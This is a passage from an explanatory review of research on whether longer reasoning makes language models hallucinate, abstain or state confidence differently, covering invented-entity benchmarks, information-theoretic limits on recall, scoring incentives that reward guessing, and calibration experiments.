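If longer reasoning makes models more willing to answer, the effect should be clearest on questions that have no answer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They recombined parts of real names and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses that treat the invented thing as real. Because a model has nothing to recall about these things, the test isolates the decision to answer.

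They found that gpt-oss-20b, the model with the largest increase in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, invented answers less often at medium effort than at low effort. But many medium-effort responses hit the token limit before reaching an answer, and the published rates exclude them. The last column below gives the possible range of rates for all questions, from counting none of the unfinished responses as invented answers to counting all of them.

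| Question about an invented term | Low effort | Medium effort, finished only | Finished at medium | Possible range at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 98% | 2–4% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80% | 33–53% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51% | 16–65% |
| Where was it discovered? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 25% | 11–86% |

Only the result for the question about meaning is firm, because medium effort would still come out slightly ahead if every unfinished response were counted as an invention. That isn't true of any of the four comparisons with invented events and other named things. Jung and Gonen left out high effort, where at most 27% of responses finished, while Zhao and colleagues compared low effort with high. The questions also didn't include an instruction to abstain when unsure. The evidence against Zhao and colleagues is therefore weak,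 though it gives some reason to doubt that more reasoning always makes gpt-oss-20b readier to answer.

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, but on facts supplied in the prompt. In one part, models read a long log of commands from a software project and answered 529 questions about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 86.4% without reasoning to 94.9% at low effort and stayed between 94% and 97% at higher settings. In another part, models answered questions about small simulated worlds. GPT-5.5 answered about 5% of questions incorrectly at every setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on questions of cause and effect rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the maximum.

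For some of the log questions, the correct answer is that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without reasoning, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstaining, but there were just over 100 such questions, so the drop at medium effort is about four answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at every reasoning setting than without reasoning. These questions don't test recall, because the models could look everything up in the prompt, but the results give little sign that newer models generally become less willing to abstain as they reason for longer.

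The most recent model in these comparisons is GPT-6 Luna. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports that on MedXpertQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, it scored 53.4% at low effort with 331 output tokens per question, and 53.0% at high effort with 924. Exam questions require reasoning as well as recall, and the options let a model eliminate some answers, but nearly tripling the output still did not improve the score.

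## What theory says more computation can recover

Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy mostly stayed flat as models reasoned for longer, and they offer a proof that partly explains why. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty is counted in bits. If 1,024 people are equally likely to have won a prize, there are 10 bits of uncertainty about the winner, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 candidates to one. A clue that rules out three quarters of them carries 2 bits. In symbols,

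*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* at the start and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives an example close to a SimpleQA question. If a founding year could be any year between 1500 and 2025, a model needs about 9 bits to store the exact one.

### A ceiling for any fixed model

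Zhao and colleagues start from Kalai and colleagues' idea of an arbitrary fact. Each question has a finite list of candidate answers, and the right one is chosen at random, with equal probabilities and independently of every other question.

The proof covers any method that only adds computation. Such a method can query a trained model as often as it likes, choose each query in light of the earlier replies, and work out a final answer from everything the model wrote. This includes long reasoning traces and majority votes, but not web search. For any given question, the theorem is

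*I*(right answer; final answer) ≤ *I*(right answer; text produced) ≤ *I*(right answer; model)

The right answer can affect the text only through the model's weights, which training has already fixed. Each query depends on the question and the text so far, and each reply depends on the weights and the query. So with the weights fixed, the model would write the same text with the same probabilities whatever the right answer was. A standard result called the data-processing inequality shows that processing data can't "create information out of thin air" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017), so the text can't contain more information about the right answer than the question and the weights do.

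If two worlds differed only in one person's birthday, and that birthday never influenced the training data in either, the same training run would produce the same weights in both. The model would then reason its way to the same date in both worlds and could be right in at most one, even with another 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

With a search tool, a model can get the right answer from search results as well as from its own memory. The ceiling on what more reasoning can recover then depends on both, so it can be higher. This fits GPT-5 mini's results, which improved with more reasoning only when it could search.

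### From bits to error rates

Zhao and colleagues turn the ceiling into a minimum error rate with Fano's inequality. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model holds *I* bits of information about the right one, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

With 1,024 candidates and 2 bits of information, the error rate is at least 1 − (2 + 1)/10, or 70%, however long the model reasons. This rate counts abstentions as errors, so accuracy is at most 30%. The minimum hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answers minus that 30%. If the model answers 90% of the questions, it gives wrong answers to at least 60% of all questions. If it answers 40%, the minimum is 10%, and if it answers 30% or fewer, the minimum is zero.

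The formula's minimum error rate can be lower than any model could achieve. With no information, the minimum is 90%, but a random guess among 1,024 candidates is wrong 99.9% of the time. Models with the same amount of information can also differ greatly in accuracy. A model that can recall one answer in five and has no information about the rest has 2 bits per question on average and is right about 20% of the time. A model that can narrow every question down to 256 equally likely candidates also has 2 bits per question, but is right only 0.4% of the time.

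For questions with few possible answers, the formula says little. With four options and one bit of information, the minimum error rate is 1 − (1 + 1)/2, or zero. It also weakens when some answers are likelier than others, as they usually are. Zhao and colleagues give a version for this case:

error rate ≥ (*H* − *I* − 1) / log₂ *m*

where *H* is the uncertainty before consulting the model. If a few famous names are the likeliest winners, *H* might be 4 bits instead of 10, and the minimum error rate drops from 70% to 10%. The strict limits therefore apply mainly to obscure facts with many plausible answers.

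Nobody can put a real model's *I* into these formulas, because mutual information is an average over the answers that might have been true and the models that training might have produced, not a property of one model and one fact. The proof shows that a ceiling exists, but not how high it is for GPT-5 on SimpleQA.

### What the ceiling leaves open

A direct answer also comes from a fixed model, so it has the same ceiling as an answer after reasoning. The theorem doesn't determine how far below that ceiling either one falls. If a model holds enough information to answer 60% of a set of questions but gets only 20% right directly, reasoning could triple its accuracy without violating the theorem.

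Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, and someone with unlimited computing power could read it. To everyone else it is useless until they decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that an observer can actually carry out:

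*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ is the lowest average uncertainty that any method in *V* can achieve. If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only limited methods, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. A fact stored in a model's weights but hard to retrieve resembles an encrypted message, and a reasoning trace may make it accessible.

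A direct answer can fall short partly because a model has a fixed number of layers. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a longer input lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. A chain of thought adds sequential steps because each new token can build on the last. In the paper's experiments, erasing the chains of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 points. Recalling one fact presumably takes far fewer steps. Listing the kings of Nepal until the tenth does take a sequence of steps, but on this account, the filler text that also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash added only parallel calculations.

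The theorem also doesn't predict that reasoning will do harm, because accuracy can rise, fall or stay flat beneath the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues state that they observed the changes in how often models answered, rather than deriving them. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the same inequality to models that diagnose pupils' misunderstandings in algebra, and concludes that reasoning can't add information about a pupil beyond what is in the work the model has seen. It too leaves open, as an empirical question, whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident.

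### Missing information or missing computation

Zhao and colleagues call a question computation-limited if the model has enough information to answer but fails to use it, and information-limited if the model has too little. Many questions are partly both. For example, a science question may require recalling a principle and then applying it, and reasoning can help with the application even if it can't supply a principle the model never learned.

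This division is circular if questions are classified by whether reasoning helps. Any question on which reasoning fails to raise accuracy can then be called information-limited, so no result could count against the theory. For example, reasoning didn't improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the information. But it may instead have stored some of the facts and be poor at searching for them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test of what the model has stored that doesn't depend on whether reasoning helps.

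Calderon and colleagues' storage test does this by giving a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. Reasoning recovered a much larger share of the facts that passed the test than of those that failed it, as the division predicts. The test could still miss some stored facts. They found that models failed the test but still recalled the fact without reasoning in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which suggests that the test seldom misses facts that are easy to recall. This result is weaker evidence about facts that are hard to recall, because a model would fail to recall those without reasoning too.

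Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller hint in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it, much as psychologists give people the first sound of a word. They left out one-token answers, which the hint would have given away. In 13 of the models, including the largest, the hint corrected 40% to 50% of the errors.

This doesn't prove that the models had stored those answers, because the hint also narrows the options. Sok and colleagues point out that someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. They therefore ran a control on four models, using questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely choices. They gave each model the right first token and, separately, a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model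 had given about the same probability. If the hint worked only by narrowing the options, the model should have completed both with equal confidence, but it was more confident after the right one on 60% to 67% of the questions.

A model would score 65% if it recognised the right start on 30% of the questions and was right half the time by chance on the rest. So the models hold some information they don't use, but perhaps on only a minority of these questions. They also had trouble using it without help. When Llama-3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and kept the completion it was most confident in, it gained little, because it was usually more confident in the completion from its own wrong start.

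When Llama-3.1 8B wrote 16 chains of thought per question, at least one reached the right answer for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This is some evidence that the hint and reasoning both recover stored facts, although some of the 16 attempts may have been right by luck.

### Facts stored only approximately

A model may also have seen a fact in training but stored it too imprecisely to reproduce it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how often this must cause errors. In their setting, there are *N* possible questions, each with one of *K* equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to *M* of them, can store at most *B* bits, and must answer questions drawn at random from all *N*. Its error rate is at least

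(*M*/*N*) · *δ*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) · (1 − 1/*K*)

The second part is the error from guessing on questions the learner never saw. The first part is the error on questions it did see, where *δ*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate when the learner has *r* bits per fact. It is the smallest *D* for which

log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1) ≤ *r*

and *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). Storing a fact perfectly takes log₂ *K* bits, or 3.32 bits when there are ten possible answers. A memory of 160 bits therefore has room for about 48 such facts. If the learner has to fit more into it, errors on facts it has seen become unavoidable:

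| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on those facts | Most it can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 49 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 173 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 426 |

If the learner has seen 500 of 5,000 possible questions, its overall error rate is at least 0.1 × 65.3% + 0.9 × 90%, or 87.5%.

Reasoning can't restore the lost precision, which follows from the same data-processing inequality. But reasoning can reduce how much a model has to store when several answers follow from one stored fact, a case Wang, Xu and Guo also analyse. For example, a model that has stored the kings of Nepal in order doesn't need to store separately which one was tenth if it can count through the list.

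To look for this effect in real models, they taught Qwen3-8B and others to match random names with digits from 0 to 9, storing the new facts in a small set of added weights whose size they could vary. Errors rose as the number of names grew, but it took more names for them to rise when the set of added weights was larger. This fits the theory but doesn't separate imprecise storage from other possible causes. In one of the models, reworded questions began to fail with fewer facts stored than questions in the original wording did. The weights hold the same information whichever wording is used, so the extra failures must come from retrieval.

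It is also unclear how often imprecise storage affects the facts people ask about. The best models in Calderon and colleagues' tests had stored nearly all of the facts, but those facts came from Wikipedia. Even a model with billions of parameters may not have enough room for obscure facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up much of the space.

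### Why scoring rewards a guess

Models often guess when they have little information about an answer, instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared.

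Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to such questions, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of being right on each of 100 questions:

| | Answers all 100 | Abstains on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer, no penalty | 15 | 0 |
| One point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one | −70 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that when grading neither penalizes wrong answers nor gives credit for abstaining, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. This also holds for models that reason or search. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing false statements.

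The same incentive can affect how a learner should use its memory. With 160 bits and 500 facts, the learner in the previous example could store 48 facts perfectly and guess the other 452, for about 93 right answers. Spreading its memory over all 500 could give up to 173, so spreading scores better on a test without penalties. But the learner would then have no way to tell its 173 right answers from its 327 wrong ones. If it stored 48 facts perfectly, it could answer those and abstain on the rest. If each wrong answer lost a point, it would score 48 this way, compared with −154 for spreading its memory and answering everything.

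This explains why models guess, but not why some guess more when they reason for longer. When wrong answers aren't penalized, the best policy is to answer every question, however long the reasoning, yet many models abstain often. Developers evidently also reward abstention, and a longer trace might lead a model to answer instead of abstaining by giving it more chances to find a candidate that seems good enough. The scoring incentive alone can't explain why Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained more as they reasoned for longer.

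## Experiments on confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if the model states low confidence in it. Researchers have reported that longer reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, which would let people rely on a model more even if it recalled no additional facts. Researchers have also reported that longer reasoning only makes the model more confident, in which case people could rely on it less.

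### Measuring calibration and ranking

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total. An invented example with 100 answers and two bins:

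| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. It cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. Here the two are equal (79% minus 65% is also 0.14) because the model is overconfident in both bins.

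A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. Suppose a model answers 65% of questions correctly and assigns 65% confidence to every answer. Another model with the same accuracy assigns 99% confidence to its correct answers and 98% to its wrong ones. The second model's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.34 when measured with ten equal-width bins.

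Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, called the ranking score below. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 65% scores 0.5, and the other scores 1. Ranking matters most for deciding when to abstain. Someone with a set of test questions can correct a model whose confidence is always 30 points too high, but adjusting the confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same number.

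Confidence can mean either stated confidence, which is a number or phrase the model writes, or token probability, which is the probability the network assigns to the words of its answer. Token probabilities are hard to interpret after a reasoning trace, because once the trace has stated that Sugeno won the prize, "Sugeno" is almost certain to come next, whether or not he won it. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models' confidence in the option they chose could rise after reasoning even when the reasoning had not guided the choice. Token probabilities are unavailable for most closed reasoning models, so researchers usually ask for stated confidence instead.

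### Experiments that find growing overconfidence

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked them to predict whether the IPCC's scientists had marked each one as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers also used 1,053 chemicals and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

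One experiment varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On 300 climate statements, the model predicted 41.7% of the labels correctly without thinking, 45.0% at its best small budget and 35.7% with 768 tokens. Its predictions were too high on average even without thinking, and thinking increased the excess. On a numerical scale, its average label for the climate statements was 6% above the experts' average without thinking and 21.3% above it with 384 tokens. For the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

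But Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask for the model's confidence in its own predictions, so their results include no calibration error in the usual sense. A model that predicts "high" for a statement the IPCC marked "medium" is wrong about the climate literature, but it might have had low confidence in that prediction.

The decline is also less steady than Lacombe and colleagues' phrase "consistently impairs" suggests. The model labeled 18 fewer of the 300 statements correctly with a 768-token budget than with no thinking, but at the largest budget its accuracy was back at 41.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 89.3% of the labels correctly with web search and 48.7% without it. The researchers conclude that models lack evidence more than reasoning. However, the IPCC prints the label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so a search could have returned the label itself.

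Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model answer five sets of questions, including SimpleQA, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The models typically gave ratings above 85%, although all of them got fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA questions right.

The researchers then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning. Averaged over all five sets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between low and high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose by much more. The SimpleQA result is the most direct evidence that longer reasoning can harm calibration on recall, because the models rated their own answers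 to closed-book questions.

Mei and colleagues also separately examined the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. On these, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But when accuracy is zero, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so any increase in confidence counts as harm, whereas the same increase would count as an improvement on questions that the models always got right. The models may therefore have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may have become more confident about everything.

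In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) tested two Llama models on 47 trick questions, such as how long a frog takes to climb a wall if it slips back every night. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly, write two or three sentences of reasoning first, work step by step, or explore several approaches and check its work. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only without reasoning.

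| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.1% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.9% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | 49.3 | 24.9 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| Reported calibration error | 0.044 | 0.104 | 0.050 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath emphasise the rise in calibration error from no reasoning to light reasoning. But the last two rows can't both be right, because the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A gap of 49.3 points means a calibration error of at least 0.493. If the gaps are correct, reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, because accuracy rose by 28 points while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. The sample is also small and possibly biased, since only 574 of the 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence.

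Their explanation is that a model commits to a hypothesis early and then writes text that supports it. The proof assumes an extreme case, in which the model picks one hypothesis at the start and never changes it. Under that assumption, more text can raise confidence but can't affect whether the answer is right. But reasoning often changed the answer in their own data, and they acknowledge that real models revise their hypotheses. The theory may still describe some traces, such as the one in which gpt-oss-20b became confident in a date for John Mylopoulos as it reasoned.

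### Experiments that find better calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, all of about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from NonambigQA (a subset of Natural Questions that excludes ambiguous questions), and four sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They rated their confidence in each answer using ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and ranking.

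Most of these comparisons are between separately trained models, so training could explain the difference. A further experiment avoids this problem by giving a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, edited versions of its own traces:

| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | NonambigQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
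| Without phrases such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy was three points higher with a full trace than with none, but calibration and ranking improved much more. When the researchers removed the alternatives that the model considered and rejected, its calibration was about as poor as with no trace. Removing phrases such as "I think" made the model more overconfident but slightly improved its ranking. These phrases seem to lower its confidence in general, without doing much to separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference.

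GPT-4.1 did most of this editing, and a trace that includes only support for the final answer naturally looks more certain. Still, the results suggest that the model bases its stated confidence partly on what its trace contains. In a trace about who set up Athens's council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had the right answer, Cleisthenes, throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose when it ruled him out.

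Qwen3-32B is a hybrid model, so the same weights can be tested with thinking on or off. When it expressed its confidence only in words, turning thinking on cut the calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. These figures come from a secondary test because the main tables give identical results for Qwen3 with thinking and another model, QwQ, which is probably a copying error. The prompt told the model to reason step by step even with thinking off, so the test compares two kinds of reasoning, not reasoning with direct answers.

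The format of the confidence also matters. When the models stated a plain number instead of choosing a band, reasoning no longer reliably improved calibration on the harder set:

| NonambigQA, plain numbers | Calibration error, ordinary / reasoning | Ranking, ordinary / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.374 / 0.380 | 0.672 / 0.770 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.217 / 0.306 | 0.702 / 0.784 |
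| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 0.357 / 0.330 | 0.647 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off / on | 0.379 / 0.380 | 0.659 / 0.725 |

Ranking improved in all four pairs, even where calibration got worse. With confidence bands, however, R1-Distill-Qwen had only a small advantage in ranking over Qwen2.5, and it lost this advantage when it sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token.

Yoon and colleagues interrupted traces at regular points and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration generally improved as reasoning models' traces went on, but not as ordinary models' traces did. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) similarly advises allowing enough test-time compute before trusting a model's stated confidence. But when Yoon and colleagues lengthened the traces by appending "Wait", calibration didn't clearly improve further.

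Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested models on puzzles with several solutions. In some puzzles, the models had to find every combination of numbers from a list that adds up to a target. In others, they had to find every timetable that satisfies a set of constraints. The researchers compared each model's confidence with the share of all solutions it found. This share is called recall, which here does not mean remembering facts.

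On the timetables, ordinary models had calibration errors above 0.78. Reasoning models did better, with o4-mini below 0.10, although the two open models stayed above 0.56. Confidence was lower when chains were longer, but the difficulty of the puzzles could explain both. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers interrupted reasoning after different numbers of reflection steps. With more steps, models found more solutions and became less confident.

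The prompt asked models to rate their confidence "in the proposed answer", without mentioning completeness. A model that lists three valid timetables out of fifty could reasonably report high confidence in those three, yet it would count as extremely overconfident. Unlike questions about a birthday, the puzzles also allow a model to detect gaps in its answer as it reasons.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also reports that models stated higher confidence after shorter reasoning, though here too question difficulty could explain the link.

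### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found the clearest improvement when they compared a full trace with no trace. Lengthening a complete trace brought no clear benefit, and Mei and colleagues found harm on SimpleQA when effort rose from low to high. Calibration on factual questions may therefore follow the same pattern as accuracy, with most of the benefit coming from the first few hundred tokens. This is plausible but not established, because no single experiment here covers that whole range on the same recall questions.

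Calibration error also depends heavily on accuracy, and therefore on how difficult the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.20 on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and 0.60 on questions it gets right 30% of the time. Mei and colleagues found that calibration error fell almost perfectly in line with rising accuracy for three of their four models, and less closely for the fourth, Claude.

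This can make the same change in confidence look helpful on one task and harmful on another. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5, so average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. Confidence also rose on SimpleQA, but accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase added to the calibration error. More reasoning seems to have made the models more confident on both sets, but accuracy rose enough to justify this only on GPQA.

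The format in which models reported their confidence could explain some of the remaining difference. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the calibration advantage that Yoon and colleagues found largely disappeared on NonambigQA when they used a similar format. SimpleQA is also harder than NonambigQA.

A model's initial calibration explains less. On questions they always got wrong, o3-mini became more overconfident than Claude, which was better calibrated from the start. But Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, whether those counterparts were well or poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.084 for GLM-4 and 0.029 for its reasoning counterpart, while the non-reasoning EXAONE model had an error of 0.130 and the reasoning one 0.104.

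Mei and colleagues didn't report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how harmful their SimpleQA result is. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right, and longer reasoning raises its confidence by 15 points on right answers and 2 points on wrong ones. If the model was already overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error would rise by about 6 points, but its confidence would be more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

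### Forecasts and estimates

Other experiments on reasoning and confidence don't involve recalling a fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions about events after their training data ended. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest calibration error (0.395), and Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest (0.120). Nel concludes that extra reasoning hurts calibration, but the experiment compares different models, not different reasoning settings of one model.

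GPT-5.2's result probably also comes from misreading the prompt. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give its confidence that the answer was "yes", and it gave a number below 50 only once. If those numbers had matched its answers, it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, because "yes" was correct that often. It was right 65% of the time, so it was almost certainly rating whichever answer it had chosen. If so, its average confidence of 80% was about 15 points too high, a much smaller error than 0.395 suggests.

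In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning effort within individual models. They asked the models for estimates, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Across the reasoning models, higher effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value.

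### Training and correcting stated confidence

Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. If it has a 30% chance of being right, it can expect 0.3 points whether it states 30% or 90%. One solution is to subtract a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If *q* is the chance of being right, then

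expected reward = *q* − [*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²] = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 points on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27. The point for a right answer is still necessary because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

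Mei and colleagues propose training of this kind, as do Hiremath and Hiremath, but neither team tried it. Earlier work used labelled examples instead of rewards. Lacombe and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. The results were promising, but the model may have fitted its training examples too closely. Lacombe and colleagues themselves trained a model with only 355 million parameters on 7,794 labelled climate statements. It predicted 53.7% of the test labels correctly, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without search. Training can therefore improve judgements about the strength of evidence, though this test again concerned the experts' confidence and not the model's own.

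Examples in the prompt can improve calibration without any training. Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B explored alternatives before answering. GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The other two models' calibration errors fell by much less. Ranking improved for all three models.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning traces to a fresh copy of that model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The improvement doesn't prove that the copies found real flaws, because any instruction that lowers an overconfident model's confidence estimates can reduce its calibration error.

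Statistical correction doesn't require changing the model. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions to measure how far the true values fell from each model's estimates, relative to the width of its stated ranges. If 95% of the true values lay within three widths of the estimate, for example, they extended every range on the remaining questions to three widths on either side. After this correction, most ranges came close to containing the true value 95% of the time. The method requires test questions similar to the ones the model will face, and wider ranges are less informative.

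## Comparisons of released models and of reasoning training

Two sets of figures from early 2025 brought the question to public attention, and they seemed to contradict each other. In January, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that its reasoning model answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model of the same size. In April, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on their safety tests, showed that o3 gave twice as many wrong answers to questions about people as o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

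The questions about people come from PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test built on public facts. The card gives the share of right and wrong answers, and the rest must be abstentions:

| | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

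On PersonQA, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26. OpenAI similarly wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. The company attributed o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge, and wrote that explaining the gap between o1 and o3 would take more research.

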